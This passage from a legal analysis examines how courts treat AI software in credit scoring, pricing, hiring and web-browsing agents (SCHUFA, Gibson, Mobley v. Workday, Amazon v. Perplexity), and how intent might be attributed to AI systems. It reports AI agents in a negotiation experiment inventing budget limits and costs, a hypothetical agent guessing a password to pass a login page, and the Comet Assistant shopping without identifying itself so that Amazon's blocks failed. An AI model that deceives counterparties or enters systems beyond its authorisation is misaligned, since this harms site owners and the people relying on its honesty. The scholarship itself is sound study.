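The Court broke Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The second condition was then easy to meet, because SCHUFA's calculation was automated whatever the bank's staff did afterwards. For the third, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a bank refused the loan "in almost all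 cases" when the score was too low. The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision where the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

The Court worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank generally could not have given her one because it lacked the information. Judge Lin raised a similar concern when she asked who would be liable for a vendor's secretly discriminatory tool.

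The formal ruling applies when a lender "draws strongly" on the score, which is looser than "in almost all cases". A bank that refuses seven in ten low scorers arguably draws strongly on the score, but the Court did not settle whether that is enough. The ruling makes SCHUFA responsible for a decision of its own, not as the bank's legal agent, and the GDPR prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. The Court also did not consider whether SCHUFA's statistical method exercised anything like judgment.

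In an American antitrust case, a court gave much less importance to how often people follow the software. Guests who had stayed on the Las Vegas Strip sued several hotels and Cendyn, which supplied the hotels with pricing software. The Ninth Circuit's August 2025 opinion, published on FindLaw as *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, describes a program called GuestRev that recommends room prices at least once a day. Hotels could put it on "autopilot", which sent its prices straight into their systems, and employees needed special permission to override a price. According to the complaint, Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations.

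The court nevertheless affirmed the dismissal. The licences did not require any hotel to charge the recommended price, and a hotel might follow the advice closely "because it trusts the recommendations" or because it finds them easy to implement. The judges compared Cendyn to a tax adviser. They also noted that the complaint did not allege which employees could override prices, so the permission requirement could have been either a serious obstacle or a formality.

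*Gibson* does not rule out that software can carry weight in a decision even when its users can reject its recommendations. The plaintiffs had abandoned their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations, and the court acknowledged that such an agreement could be illegal even if the recommendations were not binding. It also expressly left open whether a company restrains trade when it independently hands binding pricing decisions to someone else. The court looked for a restriction in the licences, whereas the CJEU looked at what banks did with the scores, because Article 22 protects the person affected by the result.

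In July 2026, another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a similar suit about Atlantic City casino-hotels and software from the same vendor. The complaint in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* again alleged that hotels accepted about 90% of the software's recommendations. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) explains that it also alleged that hotels were supposed to override a price only in "need and extreme circumstances", and that each received a score for how often it did so. The court held that these obstacles to overriding and the acceptance rate together supported an inference that the hotels had agreed to fix prices.

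Lawyers disagree about how far the two rulings conflict. Willkie's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026) suggests that the courts are arguably split. Arnold & Porter considers the rulings largely reconcilable, since the Atlantic City plaintiffs kept their claim of an agreement among the hotels and alleged that the software used each hotel's confidential data to advise its competitors. The second view seems better, because neither court treated a 90% acceptance rate as enough by itself.

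### What override rates reveal and hide

An invented example shows why a court should be careful with such figures. Two firms use the same hiring software. Each receives 10,000 applications, and the software rejects 8,000 of them. Recruiters restore 40 of the rejected applicants at Firm A and 2,400 at Firm B. The last two rows of the table show what the recruiters would have done without the software, which firms rarely know. These rows are based on the assumption that the recruiters would have advanced everyone they restored even without the software.

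| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the software rejects | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Applicants the recruiters restore | 40 | 2,400 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 30% |
| Rejections that stand | 7,960 | 5,600 |
| Of the 8,000, those whom recruiters would have advanced unaided | 100 | 4,000 |
| Applicants who lose out because of the software | 60 | 1,600 |

At Firm A, the software's rejection is final for 199 of every 200 applicants it rejects, which is "almost all cases." On Chang's scale, this low override rate makes the vendor look like Firm A's agent. At Firm B, three in ten rejected applicants get another chance, so the recruiters evidently make some of the decisions themselves.

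But the override rate does not show how many files the recruiters checked. Firm A's recruiters may have read all 8,000 files and disagreed with the software about 40. Or they may have opened only the 40 files of applicants who telephoned to complain, and restored every one. The override rate is 0.5% either way, but in the second case the recruiters disagreed with the software every time they checked it. A log of which files they opened would be more informative than the rate.

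The rate also doesn't show why people agree with the software. Perhaps nearly all of Firm A's rejected applicants lacked a licence that the job required, and any recruiter would have turned them down. In the table, the software changes the result for only 60 people at Firm A but 1,600 at Firm B, even though Firm B's recruiters override it sixty times as often. To estimate these numbers, a firm could give recruiters a random sample of applications without the software's results and compare their decisions with those made using the software.

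Which figure matters depends on the legal question. A restaurant owner who lets a manager hire the waiters has delegated the hiring, even if the manager always picks the people the owner would have picked. Likewise, if nobody at Firm A reads the rejected files, the firm has delegated the decision to the software, even though the software changes few results. But a disparate impact claim also requires a causal link between the practice and the unequal results, so the 1,600 people at Firm B may matter more for that claim.

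People may also accept software's advice because rejecting it is difficult, as it allegedly was for the Atlantic City hotels. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026) recounts the court's reasoning that casino-hotels make money when their guests gamble, so at least some should have cut room rates to fill their rooms. The complaint alleged that rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell. If users keep following advice that seems to be against their interests, it is less likely that they do so because they trust its accuracy.

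Some software makes no formal decision that a person could override. A program that ranks 10,000 applicants without rejecting any can still determine which 9,800 go unread if the recruiter only has time for 200 files. The firm would record an override rate of zero because there were no rejections to override, or it might not record a rate at all.

### A formula that nobody overrides

Suppose a clinic hires nurses using a points formula it wrote. Applicants get two points for each year of experience and five for a specialist certificate, and the clinic rejects anyone with fewer than fifteen. A vendor's program does the arithmetic, and the clinic always follows the result. The program's output settles every case, so it has full decisional weight, but the program exercises no judgment because it only applies the clinic's formula.

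Chang's scale and Judge Lin's distinction give different results here. An applicant with fourteen points never reaches a human decision-maker, which puts the program at the top of Chang's scale, but Judge Lin would presumably call it rote. Her example of a spreadsheet that filters out everyone over forty works the same way, because the filter determines exactly whom the employer excludes. Chang cites the spreadsheet, alongside the bare database, in support of the bottom of the scale, but the database doesn't filter anyone. The spreadsheet's vendor escapes liability because the employer chose the rule, even though the output fully determines who is excluded.

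"Discretion" therefore combines how far the software's output settles the result with how much the instructions left open. *Walters* is the reverse of the clinic's formula, because ChatGPT had great freedom in composing its answer but the journalist gave the answer no weight. Article 22 seems to require only that the output settle the result, so the clinic's formula could count as an automated decision. Judge Lin's test for a vendor also requires that the instructions leave something open. That makes sense if the test is meant to decide whether the vendor should share responsibility, since the clinic wrote the rule and can fairly answer for it alone.

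The answer changes if the clinic asks only for "good nurses" and the vendor's staff choose the numbers two, five and fifteen. The vendor has then exercised discretion, but only once, before anyone applied, and the program still has none when it runs. Someone who studied the program's behaviour could not tell the two versions apart, because both would reject the same people.

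## Control, and the view that software is only a tool

The more control an employer gives up when it lets a vendor decide who counts as a good nurse, the stronger the case for treating the vendor as the employer's stand-in. But at common law a legal agent must act under the principal's control, so the same facts can also suggest that the vendor is not a legal agent. The software raises a separate problem, because only persons can be legal agents and the law usually treats a program as somebody else's tool.

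### What counts as control

The Restatement requires more control for a legal agent to count as an employee than for someone to be a legal agent at all. Under section 1.01, the American Law Institute's definition of agency, the agent must act "subject to the principal's control". Under section 7.07, which covers an employer's liability for injuries to outsiders, a legal agent is an employee only if the principal has the right to control the "manner and means" of the work. A client can tell a lawyer to settle for no less than $50,000, and can dismiss a lawyer who refuses, but doesn't choose the lawyer's questions for a witness. The lawyer is therefore the client's legal agent but not an employee. A restaurant owner can tell a waiter which tables to serve and how to carry the plates, so the waiter is both a legal agent and an employee.

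Chang cites a 2020 decision in which the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, contrasted the "minimal level of control" needed for agency with the "much more significant and intrusive" control that makes an agent an employee. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Agent and Principal* blurs this distinction by defining any agent as someone subject to another's "control or right to control the manner and means" of the services. A juror who heard that instruction might well clear a software vendor whose customers have no say in how its models work, although section 1.01 requires less control.

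Control in both sections is a right that a principal can have without using it. Under a comment to section 1.01 that Desai and Riedl quote, the principal must be able throughout the relationship to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the arrangement. A client who never telephones her lawyer can still do all of this. Under another comment, which Chang relies on, someone can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control their "exercise of professional judgment". The principal may therefore lack the right to control much of the agent's work, but must be able to give orders about some of it.

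### Customers without tight control

In *Mobley v. Workday* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Lin seemed to treat customers' weak control over Workday as supporting the claim against it. She noted that nobody alleged the company and its tools were "under the tight control of its customers". If the discrimination statutes use "agent" in its common-law sense, this reasoning looks backwards, because the principal's lack of control should count against agency.

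Part of the difficulty comes from reading the sentence in isolation. In *Miller*, the Ninth Circuit had thought it unnecessary to hold supervisors liable, because their employers control them so closely. Judge Lin was distinguishing that case by explaining why liability for Workday would add something, not defining "agent". The sentence also allows for looser control, which may be all that section 1.01 requires.

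Judge Lin's test and Section 1.01 also concern control over different things. The test comes from the Eleventh Circuit's *Williams* decision, which refers to an employer that has "delegated control of some of the employer's traditional rights". That is control over hiring, which passes to the outsider. Section 1.01 concerns the control that the principal keeps over the outsider. A restaurant owner can put a manager in charge of hiring and still have the power to tell the manager to stop. Whether Workday's customers kept a similar power over Workday is a question of fact that a motion to dismiss could not settle.

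### Functional Control Inversion

Chang tries to show that an AI vendor can satisfy section 1.01 even when its customers cannot see how the software decides. He calls his solution "Functional Control Inversion" and presents it as a name for reasoning already in Judge Lin's order.

The argument starts from the fact that Title VII, the federal statute on race and sex discrimination at work, does not define "agent". In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court presumed that Congress uses settled common-law terms in their common-law sense. Chang infers that the Restatement's definition applies. The inference is reasonable, but it gives Judge Lin's ruling a different legal basis from the one she used, because she drew her test from cases about delegated functions.

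He then applies the elements of section 1.01. An employer shows its assent by signing a services agreement and uploading job postings. Workday screens applicants for the employer's purposes, and it accepts the role by performing it. These facts are rather weak evidence of agency, because a company that buys payroll software also signs an agreement and uploads its data, and that hardly makes the payroll vendor its legal agent.

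The remaining element is control. The vendor might argue that it is merely an independent contractor, since the employer can't inspect its proprietary rules or supervise them as they run. Chang replies that the parties' label for their relationship doesn't decide the matter. He could have added that an independent contractor can also be a legal agent, as a lawyer in private practice is. His main answer is that employers retain the right of control even if they seldom use it. They can end the contract, disable or reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual decisions. In his view, they have delegated only the moment-to-moment screening.

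These powers are weaker evidence than they appear, because most customers can end a subscription or change a product's settings. An employer that overrides a rejection is controlling its own decision, not the vendor. A principal differs from a customer in having the power to give the other party instructions. Suppose an employer discovers that the software marks people down for gaps in their work history, and tells Workday to stop. The employer has something like a principal's control if Workday has to comply, but only a customer's options if Workday is free to just consider the change for a later release.

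Chang could respond that a company that delivers its service through software may also take instructions through it, as a stockbroker takes orders through an online form. A court would then have to look at how much the settings let an employer specify. Workday says in its defence that its customers keep full control of hiring and choose which features to turn on, which supports Chang's argument about control but weakens the claim that the customers delegated anything. Chang also quotes a comment to section 7.07 that "all employers retain a right of control, however infrequently exercised", but the comment is about employers and their employees, so it can't establish that a software customer has the same right over a vendor.

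The name "inversion" is misleading because it suggests that losing control helps create the agency, whereas Chang's argument depends on the control employers keep. If a vendor's contract forbade customers to override a rejection, change a setting or examine the results, its software would have as much decisional weight as possible, yet the vendor would have an unusually good argument that it isn't a legal agent. A court could close this loophole by reading "agent" in the discrimination statutes more broadly than the common law does and treating the delegated function as enough. That reading fits Judge Lin's order better than Chang's does, but it abandons the common-law foundation that Chang wants to give the order.

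### How the Comet Assistant shops on Amazon

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, disagreed about who had performed a particular act. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity nevertheless launched the Assistant without a "user-agent string", a label that Amazon could have used to detect when a customer had switched the Assistant on and to block it. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) treats this choice as central to the dispute.

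Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which bars conduct while a case continues. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a rival social network needed permission from Facebook as well as from its users.

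Perplexity appealed, and the outcome depended on how the Assistant works. The law firm WSGR sets out the process that the Ninth Circuit described. For a customer who asks for batteries, it would go roughly like this:

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with information about the request.
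3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which link to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then contacts Amazon for the next page.

*9th Circuit reverses injunction*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes the court's conclusion that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity. Perplexity's servers help choose the steps, but they never communicate directly with Amazon's servers.

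### "A tool, not a person"

On August 4, 2026, a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The panel considered only whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. Following the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the judges took access to mean entering a computer system or part of one, so they had to decide whether it was the Assistant, Perplexity or the customer that had entered Amazon's system.

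The Assistant was the easiest to rule out. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and federal law defines that word to include individuals and companies. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

Perplexity is a company, so it could have been the one that accessed Amazon. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were hardly passive when they directed the Assistant around password-protected pages. The panel answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's servers. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that Perplexity had compared its customers to people who shop on Amazon while Apple's Safari browser fills in their address and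 payment details. The panel similarly viewed the customer as the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

Earlier cases didn't settle the matter. In *Power Ventures* the court assumed that the rival network accessed Facebook and concentrated on whether that access was authorized. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial court declined to find access by a browser extension that passively collected data already on its way to users, but the Assistant did more than passively collect such data.

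The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the defendant. The CFAA creates crimes as well as civil claims. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon unlawfully, customers who asked the Assistant to shop there might have been guilty of helping it.

Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason, although that part of the ruling seems less secure. The state statute defines access more broadly and also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed. A company whose servers send the instructions for each click arguably causes access. The panel held that the statute still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the customer.

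Amazon also lacked strong evidence that it needed an injunction. It complained that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the panel thought customers would blame the Assistant, which they had chosen to use. The panel also thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice.

The judges kept the ruling narrow. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Amazon can still use its terms of service to regulate how its customers use the site. The judges also did not decide whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant "in such a way as to gain entry to Amazon's servers". Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, they decided only that Amazon would probably lose its hacking claims, and sent the case back to the trial court.

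### Designing around the ruling

Calling the Assistant a tool left open whose tool it was. The customer who asks for batteries uses it, and so, in a sense, does the company whose servers direct it. The panel chose the customer largely because the messages to Amazon came from the customer's computer. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own machines, the customer could type the same request and the software could make the same clicks, but the messages would come from Perplexity's machines, and Perplexity might be the one accessing Amazon. A measure of how persistently the software looked for batteries would give the same result in both cases.

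Lawyers quickly turned this into design advice. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) lists "Architecture matters" as its first lesson for developers and recommends keeping the user's device as the point of contact with other companies' systems. WSGR tells operators to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their tools use. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), agents that do not use the customer's computer as a relay will carry more risk.

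The advice may not be practical for long. Wu points out that AI companies increasingly run their agents on their own servers, citing OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer. If the data path determines who accessed a site, many of these agents' visits could be attributed to the company instead of the user, even though the agents do the same tasks as those running on the user's device.

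Keeping the data path on the customer's computer also doesn't settle who controls the tool, a question the panel left open. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a developer that uses instructions the customer never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers who share revenue with the developer. The order might still come from the customer's laptop, but it would be harder to describe the purchase as the customer's act alone. WSGR accordingly advises companies to ask both which computers communicate and who ultimately controls what the tool does.

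Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, expects courts to examine closely what providers do for their users, but he expects no clear line at which the provider becomes the relevant actor. In comments below McCarthy's post, he recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce seats. The facts are unclear, but he understands that the brokers operated the software while RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses. That could mean Ticketmaster should have sued the brokers, or that Amazon could still beat Perplexity on another legal theory.

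### The case for the tool view

The Ninth Circuit was interpreting one statute, but agency lawyers had earlier reached a similar position on broader grounds. Wu quotes a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement that describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell expects truly autonomous systems to test this position, but sees that test as a challenge to the law's idea of a person.

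DeMott defends the tool view for current AI agents in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). Mik explains that under this view, a system's complexity, including its ability to work independently, is legally irrelevant. DeMott warns that borrowing selectively from agency law risks "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics" that give it meaning.

The law also treats a principal as knowing the material facts that its legal agent knows. If software were a legal agent, a company might therefore be treated as knowing whatever its software had processed, and perhaps whatever it could reasonably have inferred. DeMott sees a possible benefit, because outsiders could more easily prove what the company knew when it used an opaque system. Mik is more cautious, because the rule was made for human memory and it is difficult to extract "knowledge" from a neural network's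 weights.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* illustrates the practical appeal of the tool view. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so it did not have to find out how the program had produced the wrong answer about a discount. Desai and Riedl note that many chatbots only match keywords and fill in templates, and that these systems can also respond inappropriately. A customer misled by a template has the same complaint as one misled by a language model, and the tool view gives both the same remedy.

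*Moffatt* was easier than the Perplexity case, though, because the customer dealt only with the airline. Under the tool view, some person is responsible for a program's acts, but the view doesn't identify that person when a supplier and a user are both involved in running it. In a brief filed in the Perplexity case, the digital-rights group EFF argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant. That is a fair description of who starts a shopping task, but it is less clearly right about who carries it out.

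### Electronic agents and borrowed rules

A program can be an "electronic agent" under American contract law without consenting, being loyal or being under anyone's control. The definition requires that nobody review the program's action at the time, whereas section 1.01 requires that the principal have the power to intervene. The two are compatible because the statute on electronic signatures requires a person behind the action and does not make the program a party to the contract. If the Assistant placed an order that the customer had not reviewed, it could be an electronic agent under contract law and a tool under the CFAA.

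Some writers want to use agency law's rules without giving software the status of a legal agent. Kolt uses them, along with economists' work on principals and agents, to identify problems that AI agents create. Desai and Riedl propose that developers treat the law of human agents as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet by technical means.

Desai and Riedl don't want to apply the rules of agency law directly to software because the law disciplines people with lost pay, damages and dismissal, which don't deter software. One advantage of software is that a developer can require a program to report information to its user and leave it little room to disobey, while a human agent can keep quiet. Desai and Riedl find that current technical work has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty, and they would add one to the training that developers use to align AI agents with human values.

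They are also confident that online commerce already restrains AI agents, but the Perplexity case casts some doubt on this. In their example, someone asks an AI agent to buy two pints of blueberries for no more than $4 a pint. They argue that the agent can't do this unless the seller cooperates, and they stress the role of APIs, which let one company's software deal with another's. But the Assistant shopped through Amazon's ordinary web pages, against Amazon's express wishes. Amazon's technical blocks worked at first and then failed.

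Agency law's disclosure rules don't fit this dispute well either. If a legal agent conceals that they are acting for someone else, the agent becomes a party to the contract, because the seller had no chance to judge whether the hidden principal could pay. Amazon, by contrast, knew which customer's account was placing the order but wanted to know whether software was doing the shopping.

Wu would apply agency law within the CFAA. Courts would ask on whose behalf the AI agent was acting, regardless of which computer sent the messages. A provider would be presumed to share its customer's permission to use a website, but would lose that protection if it used the session for its own purposes. Wu agrees that a program cannot hold authority, so courts would ask whether the provider had exceeded the customer's authority.

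This would treat a browser on a laptop and a browser on a provider's server alike, which is an improvement, but it is harder to apply when an errand serves both the customer and the provider. Suppose the software buys the batteries a customer wanted, but from a shop that pays the provider a secret commission. Wu relies on agency law's rules about both scope and loyalty, which give different results here. An employee who acts partly for the employer is normally still within the scope of the job, but a legal agent who takes a secret commission is disloyal. Wu's test is whether the provider's use of the session went beyond what was instrumental to the customer's command. Buying the batteries was instrumental, but choosing that shop may not have been.

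*Acting with AI* classifies cases by how a person and a system work together. It uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning to separate pure tool use from "collaborative planning" and "autonomous drift", and applies the control test for independent contractors to the collaborative cases. The same program could therefore be a tool for one task and closer to a contractor for the next.

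### Why *Mobley* and *Amazon* are compatible

The two rulings interpreted different words and decided different questions, though they can seem to conflict. In 2024 Judge Lin allowed a claim against a software company as an agent, and in 2026 the appeals court that reviews her decisions called an AI agent a tool.

| | *Mobley v. Workday* | *Amazon v. Perplexity* |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the statute | "Employer" includes "any agent" | "Whoever" accesses a computer |
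| What the court had to decide | Whether Workday could count as an employer | Who accessed Amazon's computers |
| Most important facts | The work customers had allegedly delegated | Which computers communicated with Amazon |
| Approach to the statute | Broad, to protect job applicants | Narrow, because the statute is also criminal |

*Mobley* concerned the status of a company, so Judge Lin could allow Workday to be an agent while treating its software as the means of doing the work. In *Amazon*, the Ninth Circuit had to decide who accessed Amazon, and did not need to decide whether Perplexity was its customers' legal agent. If a woman hires a personal shopper to sit beside her and tell her which links to click, the shopper might be her legal agent, but the woman is the one visiting the website. Similarly, Perplexity could conceivably owe its customers an agent's duties without being the one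 that accessed Amazon.

The courts gave different weight to a company's part in the choices its software makes. Workday's alleged part in choosing candidates was a main reason the court let the claim against it proceed, but Perplexity's part in choosing clicks was not enough to make it the one accessing Amazon. The statutes' purposes explain most of this difference. A biased recommendation harms an applicant whichever computer it comes from, whereas a hacking law protects computer systems from intrusion, so it matters who accesses them. Because the panel decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's system, it did not have to consider whose intention would satisfy the word "intentionally".

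## Intent attributed to software

Intent is the legal concept closest to goal-directedness, because it concerns what someone was trying to bring about. Discretion and control are different, because a driver may be free to choose any route and still hit a pedestrian by accident. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit did not have to apply the word "intentionally" in the hacking statute. Courts will find it harder to avoid applying the word when software does something nobody asked for.

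### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

American criminal law distinguishes several mental states, often using definitions from the Model Penal Code, a statute written for legislatures to copy. Justice Elena Kagan quoted these definitions in the Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (summarised in American Law Institute, 2021). A person acts purposefully if he "consciously desires" a result, and knowingly if he is aware that the result is "practically certain", whether or not he wants it. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so grossly deviates from accepted standards.

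Courthouse News quotes examples from the case, all involving cars. A driver who steers straight at a neighbour he hates acts purposefully. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going, although he would prefer a clear road, acts knowingly. A driver who doesn't know that he will hit a child but ignores a serious risk of hurting someone acts recklessly.

Suppose one driver steers at a neighbour he hates, and a getaway driver speeds towards a pedestrian in his path. If both the neighbour and the pedestrian jump aside, the first driver turns to follow his neighbour, while the getaway driver is relieved and drives on. The getaway driver is also strongly goal-directed, but towards escape. Of the legal mental states of purpose, knowledge and recklessness, only purpose corresponds to goal-directedness towards the injury. Knowledge and recklessness depend on what a person foresaw.

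Nobody can observe a mental state, so courts infer it from conduct. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) traces this practice through several areas of law. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court held that theft of government property requires criminal intent, but accepted that juries ordinarily infer intent from the circumstances. Persistence is good evidence of intent. For example, a driver who drives at his neighbour, misses, circles the block and drives at him again is unlikely to be doing so by accident.

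Under other rules, courts can find an intent that no individual had. A court can convict a corporation by imputing an employee's mental state to it or by adding together what several employees knew. In the contract case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man said he had been joking when he agreed to sell his farm, but the court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Tort law treats a person as intending a harm that he knew was substantially certain, so in a civil suit the getaway driver would count as intending the injury.

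### When nobody has the required intent

Discrimination law is stricter about what counts as intent. Derek Mobley claimed that Workday's tools had unequal effects, and also that the company intentionally discriminated because of race and age. In a July 2024 order, Judge Lin accepted part of the second theory, agreeing that the tools could plausibly have detected that Mobley was Black and over forty. His résumé included a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, and a graduation date of 1995.

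Mobley then argued that Workday was "aware of the discriminatory effects" of its tools. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, however, an employer's awareness that a policy will hurt a protected group does not alone show an intent to discriminate, so Judge Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims. She allowed Mobley to ask to restore them if evidence-gathering reveals such an intent. His disparate impact claims, which require no intent, went ahead.

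In Judge Lin's hypothetical, the vendor knew that its tool screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. If the model instead picked up the pattern from records of past hires without anyone at the vendor knowing, then no person or company intended to exclude these graduates, even if the vendor is a legal agent. An applicant would have to rely on disparate impact.

The hacking statute leaves a similar gap. A user might ask an AI agent for a report on competitors' prices, and the agent might guess a password to get past a login page. The agent has then done what the statute describes, but as a tool it cannot be the person who "intentionally" accesses a computer. The user wanted a report and may not have known that the page existed. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes the problem in the traditional terms of criminal law, saying that the software can perform the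 wrongful act but cannot have the guilty mind. The paper warns that blame may then fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had.

Their proposed remedy is to use the software's behaviour as evidence about people. A court would treat goal-directedness as "a proxy for intent", the system's predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. It would then trace these back to the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped them. But a proxy can mislead. The software's persistence in the password example is good evidence that it was organised around getting the prices, but not that the user wanted a break-in.

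### Intent without a person

Gervais and Nay argue that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without deciding whether it has a mind. They regard legal intent as a tool for deciding when a promise binds, who deserves blame and when conduct calls for stricter duties. A court would ask whether treating the conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the rule. It would then assign the conduct to the people or companies behind the system, using existing rules on agency, electronic contracts and corporate liability.

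Gervais and Nay argue that attributing intent to software does not make it a legal person, because personhood brings many legal consequences at once, whereas attribution works one rule at a time. A system's conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. The software would gain no right to own property or sue, and a human or company would still pay. They cite *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which the Third Circuit treated an algorithm's video recommendations as TikTok's own expressive conduct without having to treat the algorithm as a legal person.

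They offer five factors for deciding when to attribute intent in this way:

- *Autonomy and initiative*: the system chooses strategies or means without a person directing it at the time.
- *Goal persistence*: it adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing its objective.
- *Inducement of reliance*: its design predictably leads people to trust it or become attached to it.
- *Opacity*: even its designers cannot reconstruct why it acted as it did.
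- *Deployment context*: it operates in a high-risk field such as finance or health care, or deals with children or other vulnerable people.

Gervais and Nay support the factors with two experiments. In one, they told an AI agent to build a web server with a login system, then sabotaged its work with missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. The agent never pursued a different goal in any of the fifty trials, including those in which it gave up. It rarely repeated a failed command and sometimes switched programming languages. It succeeded more often with all four kinds of sabotage at once than with mild sabotage, apparently because it abandoned its first approach sooner.

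In the other experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. They always reached a deal, and they invented budget limits and costs that their instructions did not mention. This result is more useful to a court because the agents adopted deception without anyone choosing that method for them. The server experiment shows that software will stick to a goal its user chose, which hardly separates the software's aims from the user's. Neither experiment included a simpler program for comparison, and Anthropic's Claude Code largely designed, ran and provisionally evaluated both.

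The table shows a test of the factors on the nurse-hiring clinic's points formula, the server-building agent and the chatbot in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, as the complaint describes it. The suit concerns a fourteen-year-old who became intensely attached to the chatbot and later killed himself. The ratings are rough because Gervais and Nay give no scale.

| Factor | Clinic's formula | Server-building agent | Companion chatbot |
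|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | None | High | Moderate |
| Goal persistence | None | High | Moderate |
| Inducement of reliance | Low | Low | High |
| Opacity | None | High | High |
| Deployment context | Hiring for health care | Test environment | Children |

Only autonomy and persistence describe goal-directed behaviour. Reliance concerns the effect on users, opacity concerns what investigators can find out, and context concerns where the software runs. The case for attributing intent may therefore be stronger for the chatbot than for the server-building agent, although the chatbot is probably less goal-directed. If a hospital started using the server-building agent, the agent's conduct would become easier to call intentional even if its behaviour stayed the same. Gervais and Nay welcome this variation, and it makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, but it makes the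 result a poor guide to the system's goals.

Opacity is the oddest of the five because it isn't evidence of purpose. A program that rejects applicants for unintelligible reasons may have no goal, and a program may obviously have a goal when anyone can read its plans. Opacity is still a good reason to relax the burden of proof, which is partly how Gervais and Nay use it.

The factors also don't identify what the system intended. Mobley needed to show an intent to discriminate, and showing that the software was generally purposeful would not have helped him. A screening program might persistently pursue low staff turnover and reject many older applicants. It would score well on the first two factors whether those rejections were its aim, its method or a side effect.

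Attributing software's intent also requires someone to attribute it to. Shruti Rajagopalan, in the abstract that Marginal Revolution published, points out that an AI agent may act with no identifiable human responsible. Gervais and Nay open with the example of an AI system running a limited liability company without continuous human oversight, which they write is allowed under the law of several American states. A court could assign the software's intent to that company and then find that the company has very little money and no person the court can question.

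They are more cautious about criminal law and would not attribute a guilty mind to software. They would instead prosecute people who recklessly deploy it, and they argue that published evidence of persistence and deception makes it harder for a company to deny that it knew the risk. A company that refuses to test its system might count as wilfully blind. This approach could work for offences that require only recklessness, but the hacking provision requires intentional access. A legislature would probably need to fill that gap with something like the endangerment offences that Gervais and Nay also suggest.

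### The Functional Intentionality Test

Courts attribute intent after something has gone wrong. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes measuring intent-like behaviour beforehand, so that companies can supervise a system more closely or give it fewer powers. Its Functional Intentionality Test (FIT) scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions. Evaluators don't need access to the system's internal workings. They give it planning problems and tasks that require tools, then interrupt or mislead it.

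| Dimension | What evaluators look for | Score of 0 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A stable goal despite ambiguity and attempts at redirection | Purely reactive | Keeps its goals across different contexts |
| Foresight | Anticipation of consequences | None | Reliably compares many possible futures |
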